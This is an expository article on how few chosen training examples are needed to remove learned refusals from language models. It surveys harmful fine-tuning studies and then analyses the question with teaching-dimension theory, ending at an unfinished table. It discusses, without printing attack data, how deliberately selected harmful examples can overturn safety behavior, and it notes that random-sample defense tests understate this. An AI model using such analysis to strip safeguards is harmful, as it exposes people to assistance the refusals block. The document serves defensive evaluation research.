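# How Few Training Examples Are Needed to Overturn a Learned Safety Behavior

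## Safety training, fine-tuning and what it means to overturn a behavior

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, the response. Developers of chat assistants train their models to refuse some prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. This trained tendency to refuse is a safety behavior. It is stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model can do, so anyone who can train the model further can also change it. Very little further training may be enough. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which ten examples removed most refusals. Both experiments and teaching theory can help explain how small such a dataset can be, and why. Teaching theory is the branch of learning theory that studies the smallest set of examples that brings a learner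 to a chosen target.

### Where refusals come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting base model continues text in the manner of its training data, including the toxic and false passages. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this mismatch.

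OpenAI's researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (about 13,000 prompts). Next, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings (33,000 prompts). Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly (31,000 prompts). A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

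Current recipes have more stages and use much more data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes three stages of base training, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse most of that recipe, reports 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset, made up of requests that a model should not simply go along with, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples.

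Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave substantive help with harmful requests at different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, the base model helped 39.0% of the time, the model after supervised fine-tuning 3.0%, and the finished Instruct model 3.9%. On a second test set, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Nearly all of the drop therefore came with supervised fine-tuning, and the rate rose slightly in the later stages. A low rate of help does not always mean that the model refused. The base model had no refusal training but still failed to help with most SORRY-Bench requests, presumably because its continuation often didn't answer them.

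Models can also learn to refuse from relatively few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the mix, made the models substantially safer. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

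A model's weights $\theta$, a list of billions of numbers, determine its policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a new, usually small, dataset. Supervised and preference training also fit this definition, but the term mostly refers to training done after the developer has finished.

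Take a dataset $D$ of $m$ prompts $x_i$, each with a desired response $y_i$. Leaving out the system prompt, the objective that Qi and colleagues write down is to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the desired responses a low probability. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. The training program takes a batch $B$ of examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

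$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and $\theta_0$ is the safety-trained model. A common economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of parameters; Microsoft uses it in its cloud fine-tuning service.

The formula has no term for safety, and the loss does not include prompts outside $D$. But the model processes those prompts with the same weights, so every training step also changes the policy on them. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals even for requests that appear in no training example.

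### The question, and three kinds of data

Let $A$ be a training method, which turns starting weights and a dataset into new weights $A(\theta_0, D)$. Given a trained policy, a target policy and the method, what is the smallest dataset that takes the model from the first policy to the second? In practice nobody needs one exact target. Someone who wants a compliant model is indifferent to the precise probability of each sentence, so the target becomes a set $T$ of acceptable weights, and the number wanted is

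$$n(\theta_0, A, T) = \min \{\, |D| : A(\theta_0, D) \in T \,\}.$$

In teaching theory, this kind of minimum is called a teaching dimension. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the batches, so a careful definition requires $D$ to reach $T$ with some stated probability. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) recommends that defenders look for this sort of guarantee, a bound on the number of samples needed to undo a defense.

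The minimum is taken over all possible datasets. Much of the literature is hard to follow on this point because three different situations have similar names.

One kind of fine-tuning data consists of examples that a teacher, someone who knows the target, chose in order to overturn the behavior. Only experiments with this kind of data bear directly on $n$, the smallest number of examples needed, and even they give only an upper bound. If fifty chosen examples are enough, $n$ is at most fifty, and a better choice might need fewer. Chosen data includes both types that Qi and colleagues distinguish: explicitly harmful examples, and examples that contain nothing overtly toxic but that the researchers wrote for the same purpose.

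Fine-tuning on data for an ordinary task can also weaken the behavior by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, call this accidental tampering, as opposed to malicious tampering. Qi and colleagues found it with widely used instruction datasets, though the damage was smaller than with harmful examples, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it for models that take sound as input. As a control, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions of two ordinary datasets but replaced the original answers with the model's own. Fine-tuning on those did far less harm, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from the new content rather than from training itself. We can infer little about $n$ from the size of an ordinary dataset, since nobody was trying to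 make it small.

In the remaining situation, the harmful data is a sample that nobody has optimized. Papers on defenses mostly use this kind of data. *SPARD* (2026), for example, takes harmful examples from existing corpora and sets their number at 10% of the task data, and *SLDR* (2026) mixes a fraction of harmful samples into the task data. Such tests measure the effect of a typical random sample, but a defense that withstands one may still fail against a deliberately chosen set. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies the related problem of backdoors, concludes that random selection substantially understates the worst case.

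### A threshold for "overturned"

The harmful compliance rate, $H(\theta)$, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Many papers call it the attack success rate. A safety behavior counts as overturned when $H(\theta)$ exceeds a stated threshold $\phi$ after fine-tuning. The set $T$ above is all weights with $H(\theta) > \phi$. This definition follows Rosati and colleagues, who let the defender choose $\phi$. *Representation Noising* (2024) uses the same condition.

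Rosati and colleagues offer two options for setting $\phi$. The strict one is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model, so any rise counts. The lenient one requires only that the defended model be less harmful after an attack than a successfully attacked undefended model, and they doubt that passing it should count as a defense at all. A dataset that raises a model's harmfulness from 4% to 15% has overturned the behavior by the strict standard but would hardly count by the lenient one.

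The rate also depends on what counts as an answer. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade responses to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. *SPARD* also uses a five-point scale, but counts everything above 2. A model whose every response earned a 3 would have a rate of 0% under Qi and colleagues' rule and 100% under *SPARD*'s. *SLDR* uses a classifier that labels each output safe or unsafe. Example counts from papers with different rules therefore can't be compared without checking each paper's rule.

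For tampering to count as successful, Hossain and colleagues also require the model to keep most of its general abilities, which seems right. In their main comparison, its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning may fall by at most a tenth. Without some limit like this, heavy-handed training that stops a model from refusing but also leaves it without much use would count as a success.

### How steady the measurement is

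Estimating how many examples overturn a safety behavior requires a reliable way to measure safety. Fraser and colleagues set out to study safety loss and found that they first had to check whether such a measurement was possible. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and tested the resulting models on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench.

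Data and settings were the same within each group of five. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly, the share of harmful requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. With $\phi$ at 0.8, only the second seed overturns the behavior; with $\phi$ at 0.5, both do. Testing the same model five times also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

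The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the checkpoints it links to carry the names that Meta and Mistral use for their base versions. It is therefore unclear how much safety training the models had to begin with, though the finding that results vary between seeds holds either way.

Part of the noise comes from sampling. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Responses were labeled as refusal, partial help or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The overall rate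 is steadier than the label of any one prompt because many of these changes cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but they do not cancel out over just a few. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% from two independent runs of an identical configuration, a difference of two responses on a test of ten prompts. On a test that size, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%.

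A claim that a given number of examples overturned a behavior should rest on several random seeds and a few hundred test requests, unless the measured rate is so far past the threshold that noise cannot explain it.

### Examples, passes, steps and tokens

"How much data" can mean at least four quantities: the number of distinct examples, passes over the data (epochs), update steps, or total examples processed. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a model on 14,624 distinct examples with a batch size of 32. Each pass took 14,624 / 32 = 457 update steps, so the five passes took 2,285. The model processed 73,120 examples in all, but the example count is the number of distinct ones, 14,624. At the same batch size, a dataset of 32 examples repeated 457 times would also take 457 steps.

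The number of tokens can also differ between datasets with the same number of examples. The researchers cut Alpaca to the same number of examples as Dolly, but a Dolly run cost $37.95 and an Alpaca run $17.42 because the Dolly examples contain more text.

The minimum $n$ counts examples, while passes and steps are part of the training method $A$. Much of the work on defenses reports resistance in steps. For example, Rosati and colleagues define two kinds of resistance, the weaker of which is the number of training steps an attacker needs to pass $\phi$. A model that withstands a thousand steps on one dataset has not been shown to withstand a thousand examples, or even fifty different ones.

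### Who can fine-tune

A model can be fine-tuned through a vendor's service or, if its weights are open, directly. With a service, the customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model, and the customer can use the result but doesn't receive the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. The vendor can also inspect the data and test the model before releasing it. Fraser and colleagues saw a log entry for such a test. On average, their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models were safer than the original, while the fine-tuned open models were less safe.

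OpenAI is closing that service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers supply the data and write their own training loop for models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, most of which have public weights.

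In the other setting, the weights are public, and anyone who downloads them can train the model on their own or rented hardware, with any data and any method. Someone with the weights chooses both $A$ and $D$, while a vendor that runs the training fixes $A$ and lets the customer choose only $D$. For the same model and threshold, the smallest sufficient dataset is therefore never larger with public weights than under a service, because someone with the weights could copy the vendor's method and may find a better one.

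## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that fix a target

The smallest sufficient dataset depends on the training method, and training a large neural network is too complicated to analyze directly. Teaching theory began with a learner simple enough that one can often find the smallest dataset by hand. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992; journal version 1995) gave the standard definitions, and Shinohara and Miyano developed the same framework independently.

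### A learner that keeps every consistent hypothesis

Take a set $X$ of instances, here requests to a model. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every instance a label, such as "comply" or "refuse". The learner begins with a class $C$ of hypotheses that it treats as possible, and each training example is an instance together with the label that the teacher's target gives it. After a dataset $D$, what remains is the version space, the set of all hypotheses that agree with every example so far:

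$$V(D) = \{\, h \in C : h(x) = y \text{ for every } (x, y) \in D \,\}.$$

This learner drops a hypothesis only when an example contradicts it. When it has to act, it may use any hypothesis still in $V(D)$, and the teacher has no influence over which. The teacher can therefore be certain of the result only if the target $h^*$ is the sole survivor. A dataset that achieves this is a teaching set for $h^*$, and the size of the smallest one is the teaching dimension of $h^*$:

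$$\mathrm{TD}(h^*, C) = \min \{\, |D| : V(D) = \{h^*\} \,\}.$$

The teaching dimension of the whole class, $\mathrm{TD}(C)$, is the minimum number of examples needed to fix the hardest target in the class. For overturning refusals, the number needed for one particular target matters more, since the teacher wants to teach only that target.

The definition doesn't require the teacher to have good intentions. If the teacher's target is a model that complies with harmful requests, a harmful request paired with a compliant answer is a correct example because it agrees with that target. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats data poisoning as a teaching problem in which the attacker is the teacher.

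Goldman and Kearns required a teaching set to work on every consistent learner so that the teacher and learner could not rely on a prearranged code. Suppose the two had numbered the hypotheses and the instances beforehand and agreed that the fifth instance stands for the fifth hypothesis. One example would then be enough to teach any hypothesis, regardless of the example's label, and the number of examples needed would not measure anything about learning.

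### Thresholds: two examples, however long the scale

Suppose every request has a risk score from 1 to 10, and the model refuses those at or above a threshold $t$. The threshold can be any whole number from 1 (refuse everything) to 11 (refuse nothing), so the class has eleven hypotheses.

To teach $t = 7$, the teacher shows a request with score 6 labeled "comply" and one with score 7 labeled "refuse". The first example eliminates thresholds 1 to 6, the second eliminates 8 to 11, and only 7 is left. A pair like this, with one example on each side of the boundary, works for every threshold from 2 to 10. A single example can't isolate any of these thresholds, because "comply" at score $x$ leaves all thresholds above $x$, and "refuse" at score $x$ leaves all thresholds up to $x$. One example is enough only at the ends of the scale, where "refuse" at score 1 fixes the model that refuses everything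 and "comply" at score 10 fixes the model that refuses nothing. Removing all refusals from this learner therefore takes one example, provided that it is the riskiest request on the scale.

Without a teacher, the learner sees requests drawn at random, with each score equally likely. To fix $t = 7$, the sample must include both a 6 and a 7. This takes 15 draws on average, 5 to get one of the two and 10 more to get the other, and a 95% chance of having both takes 35 draws. A learner that can choose requests and ask for their labels needs at most four questions for eleven hypotheses, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining range and discard about half the hypotheses each time.

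The differences grow with the length of the scale:

| Number of scores | Random draws needed, on average | Questions needed, at most | Examples chosen by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 20 | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues give the continuous version, in which the threshold is a real number between 0 and 1 and the learner must locate it to within 0.001. Random sampling takes on the order of 1,000 examples, asking takes about 10, and the teacher still needs 2. Goldman and Kearns point out that, in the worst case, asking never takes fewer examples than teaching, because the questions and their answers form a dataset that rules out all but one hypothesis, and a teacher could have supplied the same dataset.

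A customer who uploads a fine-tuning dataset chooses the examples, as the teacher does. Testing a defense with harmful examples drawn at random from a corpus corresponds to the column for random draws. On a scale of 1,000 scores, that column gives 750 times as many examples as a teacher needs.

Richer classes can need just as few examples. Goldman and Kearns prove that axis-parallel boxes on a $d$-dimensional grid have a teaching dimension of $2 + 2d$, whatever the size of the grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, with 400 points, six examples fix any rectangle: two opposite corners labeled as inside, and two points just outside the rectangle next to each of those corners. The corners stop the rectangle from shrinking, and the outside points stop each side from moving out.

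Another of their classes consists of rules that apply when certain features are all present. If a rule requires $r$ of $n$ features, the smallest teaching set has $\min(r+1, n)$ examples. The teacher first shows an instance with only the required features, which proves that no others are necessary. Each remaining example is labeled negative and leaves out one required feature, which proves that this feature is necessary. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible instances, and teaching a rule that requires three features takes four examples.

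### When every exception has to be shown

For other classes, a teacher can do little to reduce the number of examples needed. One such class has $n + 1$ hypotheses about $n$ requests: "comply with all" and, for each request $i$, "comply with all except request $i$". The target is "comply with all".

An example that shows compliance with request 1 eliminates only the hypothesis in which request 1 is the exception. The other hypotheses remain possible because they also predict compliance with request 1. Each new request shown eliminates one more hypothesis, so the learner may still refuse any request that is missing from the data. The teaching dimension of "comply with all" is therefore $n$. With 10,000 requests, the teacher needs 10,000 examples, and careful selection does not reduce that number because all the examples are equally informative.

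Goldman and Kearns use this class, in different words, to show how large the teaching dimension can get. No class of the same size can have a larger one, because every example in a smallest teaching set must eliminate at least one hypothesis that the other examples don't. The teaching dimension therefore never exceeds $|C| - 1$, which here equals $n$. Each of the other hypotheses can be taught with one example, since a refusal of request $i$ shows that $i$ is the exception. If "comply with all" were not in the class, the teaching dimension of the class would be 1. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that whenever the teaching dimension is at least $|C| - k$, removing some single hypothesis brings it down to $k$ or less.

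The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the standard measure of how many random examples a class needs, is only 1 here, even though the teaching dimension is large. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of instances to which the class can give every combination of labels. No hypothesis in this class refuses two requests, so no pair of requests can get all four combinations. Goldman and Kearns also construct a class with the opposite pattern, in which one example teaches any hypothesis but the VC dimension is $\log_2 |C|$, the largest value possible for a finite class. Results about how much random data a model needs therefore don't directly establish how much chosen data it needs.

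The VC dimension can be so low here because learning from random examples tolerates a small error, while a teaching set must fix the target exactly. But overturning refusals only requires a harmful compliance rate above a threshold $\phi$, not compliance with every request. Every hypothesis in the exceptions class already complies with at least $n - 1$ requests, so on a test of 330 harmful requests, the size that Qi and colleagues used, the rate is at least 329/330 before the teacher shows any examples. All of the teaching examples serve to rule out one last refusal, which a real attacker would hardly notice. Goldman and Kearns mention a variant of teaching in which the examples need only eliminate hypotheses that are far from the target, which looks like the better model for fine-tuning.

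Relaxing the goal doesn't help in every hypothesis class. A learner that treats all $2^n$ possible combinations of refusals as hypotheses memorizes its examples without generalizing to other requests. After $k$ examples of compliance, it may still refuse the other $n - k$ requests, so the guaranteed compliance rate is $k/n$. Exceeding $\phi = 0.8$ on 330 requests would take 265 examples, all taken from the test requests, and ten examples would guarantee a rate of 3%. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with ten examples, so a language model can't be a learner of this kind.

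### Learners that prefer some hypotheses

Real learners don't treat all consistent hypotheses alike. Given a hundred examples of compliance and no refusals, most people would conclude that the rule is to comply, and would not keep an open mind about request 101. Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, build this into the theory. Their learner has a preference order over the hypotheses and picks the most preferred one that agrees with the data. The teacher no longer has to eliminate hypotheses that the learner ranks below the target, because the learner would not pick them anyway. Writing $C_{\prec h}$ for the set of hypotheses ranked below $h$, the cost of teaching $h$ becomes

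$$\mathrm{PBTD}(h, C, \prec) = \mathrm{TD}(h,\; C \setminus C_{\prec h}).$$

If the learner prefers the hypothesis with the fewest exceptions, it ranks "comply with all" above everything else in the exceptions class. It therefore chooses that hypothesis without seeing any examples, so the number needed to teach it falls from $n$ to 0. Each one-exception hypothesis still takes one example, the exception itself, so the number needed for the hardest target in the class falls from $n$ to 1.

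Zero examples is an odd answer for a model that starts out refusing, but a small change to the learner gives a closer analogy. The hypotheses are again all $2^n$ combinations of refusals, but the learner now ranks "refuse all" first, "comply with all" second, and the mixed rules below both. With no data, this learner refuses everything. One example of compliance with any request contradicts "refuse all", so the learner switches to "comply with all", the highest-ranked hypothesis that remains. That single example changes its behavior on all $n$ requests, however large $n$ is. The memorizing learner, which differs only in how it ranks the same hypotheses, needed all $n$ examples for the same target.

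A preference order can't make every target easy to teach. For a finite class, Gao and colleagues prove that under any order at least one hypothesis needs as many examples as the easiest hypothesis needs without an order. When the class contains all combinations of refusals, every hypothesis needs $n$ examples without an order, so some hypothesis must still need $n$ with one. In the example just given, the irregular mixtures of refusal and compliance are the hypotheses that need $n$. If the learner ranked "comply with all" at the bottom, it would need $n$ examples too. How easily someone can teach a model to comply with everything therefore depends on how highly training leads the model to rank uniform compliance relative to irregular mixtures.

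The preference-based teaching dimension of a class, $\mathrm{PBTD}(C)$, is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest target under the best possible order, which assumes that teacher and learner can choose the order to suit teaching. A language model's order comes from its architecture, earlier training and optimizer, and the attacker has to take it as it is. The relevant quantity for fine-tuning is therefore $\mathrm{PBTD}(h, C, \prec)$, where $\prec$ is the model's own order, which nobody knows how to write down.

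Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, had earlier derived an order from the class itself. Their procedure removes the hypotheses with the smallest teaching dimension, recomputes the teaching dimensions within what is left, and repeats until nothing remains. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest teaching dimension at which any hypothesis is removed. In the exceptions class, the first round removes all $n$ one-exception hypotheses, each of which needs one example. "Comply with all" is then alone and needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1. Hypotheses that survive to a later round act as the preferred ones, since the teacher needn't distinguish them from anything already removed.

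Their main example is the class of rules over $m$ yes-or-no features in which each feature must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant, together with the rule that never applies. Singling out the rule that never applies takes all $2^m$ instances, but the recursive teaching dimension is 2 for every $m \geq 2$. Two positive examples that agree on the relevant features and differ on all the others are enough, because the learner assumes, as many people would, that whatever stayed constant is required.

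Zilles and colleagues also consider a learner that reasons about the teacher. A teacher with an exception in mind would have shown it, so a learner that sees one example of compliance can conclude that there are no exceptions. This too reduces the count for the exceptions class to 1, but the learner must know that a teacher chose its examples. Zhu and colleagues note that most learning algorithms just process the data they get. Gradient descent is one of these, so a built-in preference is the better analogy for fine-tuning.

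The recursive and preference-based dimensions are equal for finite classes, as Gao and colleagues show, but can differ greatly for infinite ones. If the risk score is a real number and the target is an interval from 0 to some $a$, no finite dataset determines $a$, because a slightly longer interval always fits the data too. This is true for every $a$, so the recursive procedure has no easy hypotheses to remove first, and the recursive dimension is infinite. A learner that prefers shorter intervals needs only one example, the point $a$ with a positive label. For regions bounded by a flat surface in any number of dimensions, the preference-based dimension is at most 6, while the recursive dimension is again infinite.

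Goldman and Mathias rule out coding tricks by requiring that, once the learner has the teaching set, further correct examples never change its answer. Preference-based and recursive teaching both meet this test. A preference-based learner passes because additional examples that agree with the target can only eliminate its rivals. The learner that reasons about the teacher can fail, as Zilles and colleagues show with a small class of threshold rules. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) generalizes preference-based teaching by letting the preference depend on the learner's current hypothesis, and recovers the older dimensions as special cases. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2016) extends the definition of teaching dimension to learners that choose one hypothesis by optimization.

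### From labels to policies

So far the learner has had only two labels to choose from, but a model's policy selects among many responses. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner with any finite number of actions. In behavior cloning, the teacher shows the learner some states with the right action for each, and the learner infers a policy for all states. Supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with prompts as states and responses as actions.

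The learner describes each combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$ by a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s, a)$. (This $\phi$ is a function and has nothing to do with the threshold for overturning.) Its hypotheses are weight vectors $w$. In each state it takes the action with the highest score $\langle w, \phi(s, a) \rangle$, where the brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Showing action $a$ in state $s$ tells the learner that $a$ must score higher than every alternative $b$:

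$$\langle w, \psi_{sab} \rangle > 0, \qquad \psi_{sab} = \phi(s, a) - \phi(s, b).$$

The vector $\psi_{sab}$ is a feature difference. With $|A|$ actions, each demonstration produces $|A| - 1$ of these inequalities, and the version space consists of all $w$ that satisfy every inequality so far. Because the inequalities restrict $w$ rather than the actions in individual states, a demonstration in one state also limits what the learner can do in other states.

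Suppose the learner complies with a request of risk score $x$ when $w_1 x + w_2 > 0$, and the target is to comply with every request scored from 1 to 10. Two demonstrations are enough, one at $x = 1$ and one at $x = 10$, because a straight line that is positive at both ends is positive everywhere in between. The earlier learner needed only one demonstration because its refusals always lay at the high end. This learner could also refuse only the low scores, so it needs a second demonstration to rule that out.

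The researchers illustrate this with a game that has six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges, and at least one slot is full. That makes $5^6 - 1 = 15{,}624$ boards. The rule to teach is to pick the diamond with the most edges and, in a tie, the one furthest to the right. A teacher who knows nothing about the learner might demonstrate the right pick on all 15,624 boards. But the learner represents each pick by only two numbers, the position of the slot and the number of edges, and two boards are enough to teach it the rule.

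To see why, look at the feature differences. Each has the form (difference in position, difference in edges), comparing the right pick with an alternative. If the two diamonds have equally many edges, the right pick is further to the right, and the difference is $(1, 0)$ or a multiple of it. Otherwise the right pick has at least one more edge, and its position may be anywhere from five slots to the left to five slots to the right. The most demanding case is $(-5, 1)$: the right pick is in slot 1 and has just one edge more than a diamond in slot 6. The two differences amount to

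$$w_1 > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_2 > 5 w_1.$$

In words, each slot further right raises the score, and one more edge raises it by more than five slots do. Suppose the right pick is three slots to the left of a rival and has two more edges. The difference is $(-3, 2)$, which equals $2 \cdot (-5, 1) + 7 \cdot (1, 0)$, so its score is positive whenever the scores of $(-5, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ are. Every comparison on every board can be decomposed in the same way.

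The non-negative combinations of the feature differences form a cone. Its extreme rays are its edge directions, which no combination of other directions in the cone can produce. In the diamond game they are $(1, 0)$ and $(-5, 1)$. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the whole policy if and only if it produces at least one feature difference on each extreme ray. One board can't cover both rays, because $(-5, 1)$ requires the right pick to be in slot 1, while $(1, 0)$ requires it to lie to the right of an equally good diamond. The minimum is therefore two boards.

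The teaching problem is now finite. Given a list of the extreme rays and which of them each state covers, the teacher chooses the fewest states that together cover them all. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem.

A second test problem in the same paper, the polygon tower, gives a very different result. Its states are numbered 2 to $n$, and the teacher wants the same action in all of them. State $s$ produces $s$ feature differences, spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a regular polygon, and each of these directions is an extreme ray. A hexagon contains the corners of a triangle, so demonstrating state 6 makes state 3 unnecessary. In general, a state is unnecessary when one of its multiples is also a state, so the teacher has to demonstrate only the states above $n/2$. For $n = 44$, the largest size tested, that is 22 of the 43 states.

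A policy over 15,624 states takes two demonstrations, while a policy over 43 states takes 22, even though the smaller policy chooses the same action in every state. The count depends on how the learner generalizes, that is, on how many independent constraints the target places on the weights and how many of these one example can supply. Neither the number of situations a behavior covers nor how simply a person could describe it determines the count. If a model's refusals of thousands of different requests all depend on a few shared features, a few examples could be enough to reverse them all, but an attacker would have to reverse them one by one if the model had stored each refusal separately, as in the exceptions class.

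This theory may not apply directly to language models. Bharti and colleagues assume that the features are fixed, that the teacher knows them, and that some weight vector produces the target policy in every state without ties. Fine-tuning a network changes its features, and an attacker usually doesn't know them. They also let the learner pick any weight vector in the version space, so their count is the number of examples needed to guarantee success for every consistent linear learner. A particular learner might reach the target with fewer.

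### Finding the smallest set is hard

Goldman and Kearns show that the older problem of finding a smallest teaching set is also a set cover problem. The chosen instances must cover all $|C| - 1$ wrong hypotheses, and each instance covers those that its label eliminates. In the threshold class, each example eliminates a long run of hypotheses, so two examples are enough. In the exceptions class, each example eliminates only one hypothesis, so all $n$ examples are needed.

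Set cover is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Finding a smallest teaching set is also NP-hard, according to Goldman and Kearns, even when each instance is a positive example of at most three hypotheses. Bharti and colleagues prove the same for linear behavior cloning by showing how to turn any set cover problem into a teaching problem. The follow-up by Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2024), *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, shows that the problem is NP-hard when there are more than two actions. With only two, each demonstration produces a single feature difference and covers at most one extreme ray, so a smallest teaching set is easy to find.

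Approximate solutions are much easier to find. The algorithm of Bharti and colleagues first identifies the extreme rays, which it can do efficiently with a series of linear programs. It then repeatedly picks the state that covers the most rays not yet covered. A state covers at most $|A| - 1$ rays, and the paper gives $\log(|A| - 1)$ as the approximation ratio, meaning that the resulting dataset $\tilde{D}$ and the smallest one $D^*$ satisfy

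$$|\tilde{D}| \leq \log(|A| - 1) \cdot |D^*|.$$

The formula can't be exact for two actions, where the logarithm is zero, so it is best read as a rate of growth. The textbook guarantee for this greedy method is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$ with $k = |A| - 1$, which is about 2.3 for the six actions of the diamond game. In practice the method did better, finding a set of two boards for the diamond game and a set of the smallest possible size for each of the twelve polygon towers the researchers tried, from $n = 3$ to $n = 44$.

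For a language model the guarantee is weaker. If an action is the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the greedy set could be about 12 times larger than the smallest. If an action is a whole response of 100 tokens, the factor exceeds 1,000, and the bound is useless in practice.

The NP-hardness of finding the exact minimum in the worst case does little to protect a model, because an attacker doesn't need the exact minimum. Thirty examples work as well as twenty if both are easy to obtain. The difficulty mainly affects people who want to measure a model's resistance. If researchers overturn a behavior with fifty examples and then fail with forty, they learn that those particular forty don't work, but they may have no practical way to check whether a different forty would.

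## A learner that starts from a trained policy

Fine-tuning starts from weights set by earlier training, whereas a version-space learner has no such starting point. Liu and Zhu took a step towards modelling fine-tuning by studying learners that minimize a loss plus a penalty on the weights. Their penalty pulls the weights towards zero. If it instead pulls them towards the weights of a safety-trained model, we can use the same reasoning to work out how many examples it takes to reverse a trained decision.

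### Why the classic definition gives infinity

If the risk scores and the refusal threshold can be any real numbers, a slightly different threshold will also fit any finite dataset, as with the intervals above. No finite dataset is enough to identify the target threshold, so the teaching dimension of every threshold is infinite.

In practice, though, two examples are enough. A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Given one example at 0.69 and one with the opposite label at 0.71, it puts the threshold at 0.70. The classic definition doesn't capture this because it leaves out how the learner chooses among the hypotheses that fit the examples.

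Liu and Zhu build that choice into the definition. Their learner describes each input by a list of numbers $x$, has a list of weights $\theta$ of the same length, and picks the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i^\top \theta,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i^\top\theta$ is the learner's score for input $i$, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The teaching dimension of a target $\theta^*$ is now the size of the smallest dataset for which $\theta^*$ is the only minimizer. The teacher may construct any input and give it any permitted label.

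### What three standard learners need

Liu and Zhu work out the number for three learners. Ridge regression predicts a real value and uses squared-error loss. The SVM and logistic regression are classifiers with labels $y = \pm 1$. The SVM uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\,x^\top\theta)$, and logistic regression uses the smoother $\log(1 + e^{-y\,x^\top\theta})$. Each learner may also have a bias term, a constant added to every score and excluded from the penalty. In the table, $w^*$ is the target weights without the bias, the targets are nonzero, and $\tau_{\max} \approx 0.2785$.

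| Goal | Bias term | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
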